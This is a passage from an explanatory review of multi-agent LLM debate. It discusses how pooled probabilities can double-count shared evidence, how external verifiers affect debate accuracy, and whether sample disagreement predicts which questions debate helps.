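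The GPQA comparison may be less reliable than it looks. The single models' scores are all possible on a test of 198 questions, but no single run on 198 questions can produce the factor graph's score of 43.64%, which equals 24 out of 55. If the test had only 55 questions, a ten-point lead would be five or six questions. The method also works only on multiple-choice questions, so it couldn't merge the hospital's three reports.

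Any method that pools probabilities can also count the same evidence twice. *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (2026) explains that agents can combine their beliefs by multiplying them, without revealing their evidence, if each agent has independent evidence and reports exactly the probability that evidence implies. Suppose two answers start out equally likely, and two agents with separate evidence both give the first answer a probability of 80%. That is odds of 4 to 1 from each agent, and multiplying them gives 16 to 1, or 94%. If both agents read the same report, the right figure is still 80%. The hospital's agents all read the same three documents, so multiplying their probabilities would make the panel far too confident.

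### Checks from outside the conversation

All of these methods rely on the agents' own judgments, on records of past accuracy, or on another model. A code interpreter, a calculator or a source lookup can test an answer directly. The result doesn't depend on how many agents support the answer or how confident they sound. The test can also provide information that none of the agents had. When it does, the proof that discussion adds no information among agents with the same evidence doesn't apply.

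Research on human groups suggests why an outside check could help. A member who can show that their answer is right tends to persuade the others. An outside check shows agents that an answer is right even if they can't follow the argument for it.

The check doesn't have to be perfect. *PACE* calculates how good it must be if it decides which changes of answer to accept during a debate. Let p be the share of answers that are right before a round, and κ the rate at which wrong answers become right divided by the rate at which right answers become wrong. If the verifier rejects a share m of good changes, the round raises accuracy only if the share f of bad changes it accepts satisfies

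f < κ × (1 − p)/p × (1 − m).

In the earlier example, where a round of debate lowered accuracy from 90% to 84%, κ is 3, and the agents propose 30 good changes and 90 bad ones for every 1,000 answers. If a verifier rejects a tenth of the good changes, it accepts 27 of them, so it must accept fewer than 27 of the bad ones (less than 30%) for accuracy to rise. If it accepts 10% of the bad changes, accuracy rises to 91.8%. If it accepts none, the threshold p* rises to 100%, so further debate can't lower accuracy.

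Such a check covers only what someone uses it to test. In the hospital case, a calculator would confirm that 18 divided by 116 is about 16%, but it wouldn't show whether that was the right quantity to calculate. A search of the contract would find the liability clause but wouldn't determine how much liability the hospital should accept. A faulty program passes its software tests if they don't cover the fault.

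A verifier can also make debate unnecessary. If each independently written program has a 20% chance of being right, and the tests are perfect, at least one of ten programs will pass 89% of the time. *PACE* therefore requires any comparison to give both sides the same verifier. One of the favourable multi-agent results in its audit, 96.5% against 57.0%, came from a comparison in which the two sides had unequal tools. In its own small test, on 80 Python tasks with the evidence split among agents and a verifier available, debate scored 8.7 points higher than a placebo debate. The interval for that difference was −1.3 to 18.8 points, so the result is inconclusive.

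### Predicting which questions need a debate

Debate would use less compute and do less harm if a program could limit it to questions where it helps. Hu, Shen and Lakshmipathi (2026), in *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases*, tested whether disagreement among a few low-compute samples identifies those questions. They compared a single answer, a vote among three samples, and a debate between two agents with a moderator. Each method could generate up to 960 tokens, but debate used far more of them than the vote did.

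On 300 MuSiQue questions, choosing a method that gave the right answer whenever one did would have beaten the best single method by about 14 points with both Llama 3.1 8B and Ministral 3 8B. Some of that margin is luck, since three attempts will include a right answer more often than one even if the methods are equally good. A simple rule of debating only when all three samples differed gained 1.3 points with Llama and 1.7 with Ministral, though both gains could be due to chance.

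The Llama results show why the rule achieved so little:

| Three samples | Questions | Vote right | Right answers that debate lost | Wrong answers that debate fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All agree | 127 | 66 | 18 | 17 |
| Two agree | 99 | 43 | 17 | 14 |
| All differ | 74 | 12 | 2 | 16 |

Debate was safest when all three samples differed, mainly because the vote had only 12 right answers there for debate to overturn. Debate fixed about a quarter of the vote's wrong answers in every row, so disagreement indicated where debate would do little damage but not which wrong answers it would fix. At least two samples agreed on 31 of the 47 questions where debate helped. The paper's abstract describes all 31 as unanimous, but only 17 were.

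Systems that debate only when the first answers look doubtful would miss those 17. Hu, Shen and Lakshmipathi tried to find such cases by asking Llama for one reason its answer might be wrong, then asking it to keep or change the answer. Llama changed its answer on all 127 unanimous questions, including the 66 it had got right. They caution that the wording of the request may have caused this, and they didn't test asking for a reason the answer might be right.
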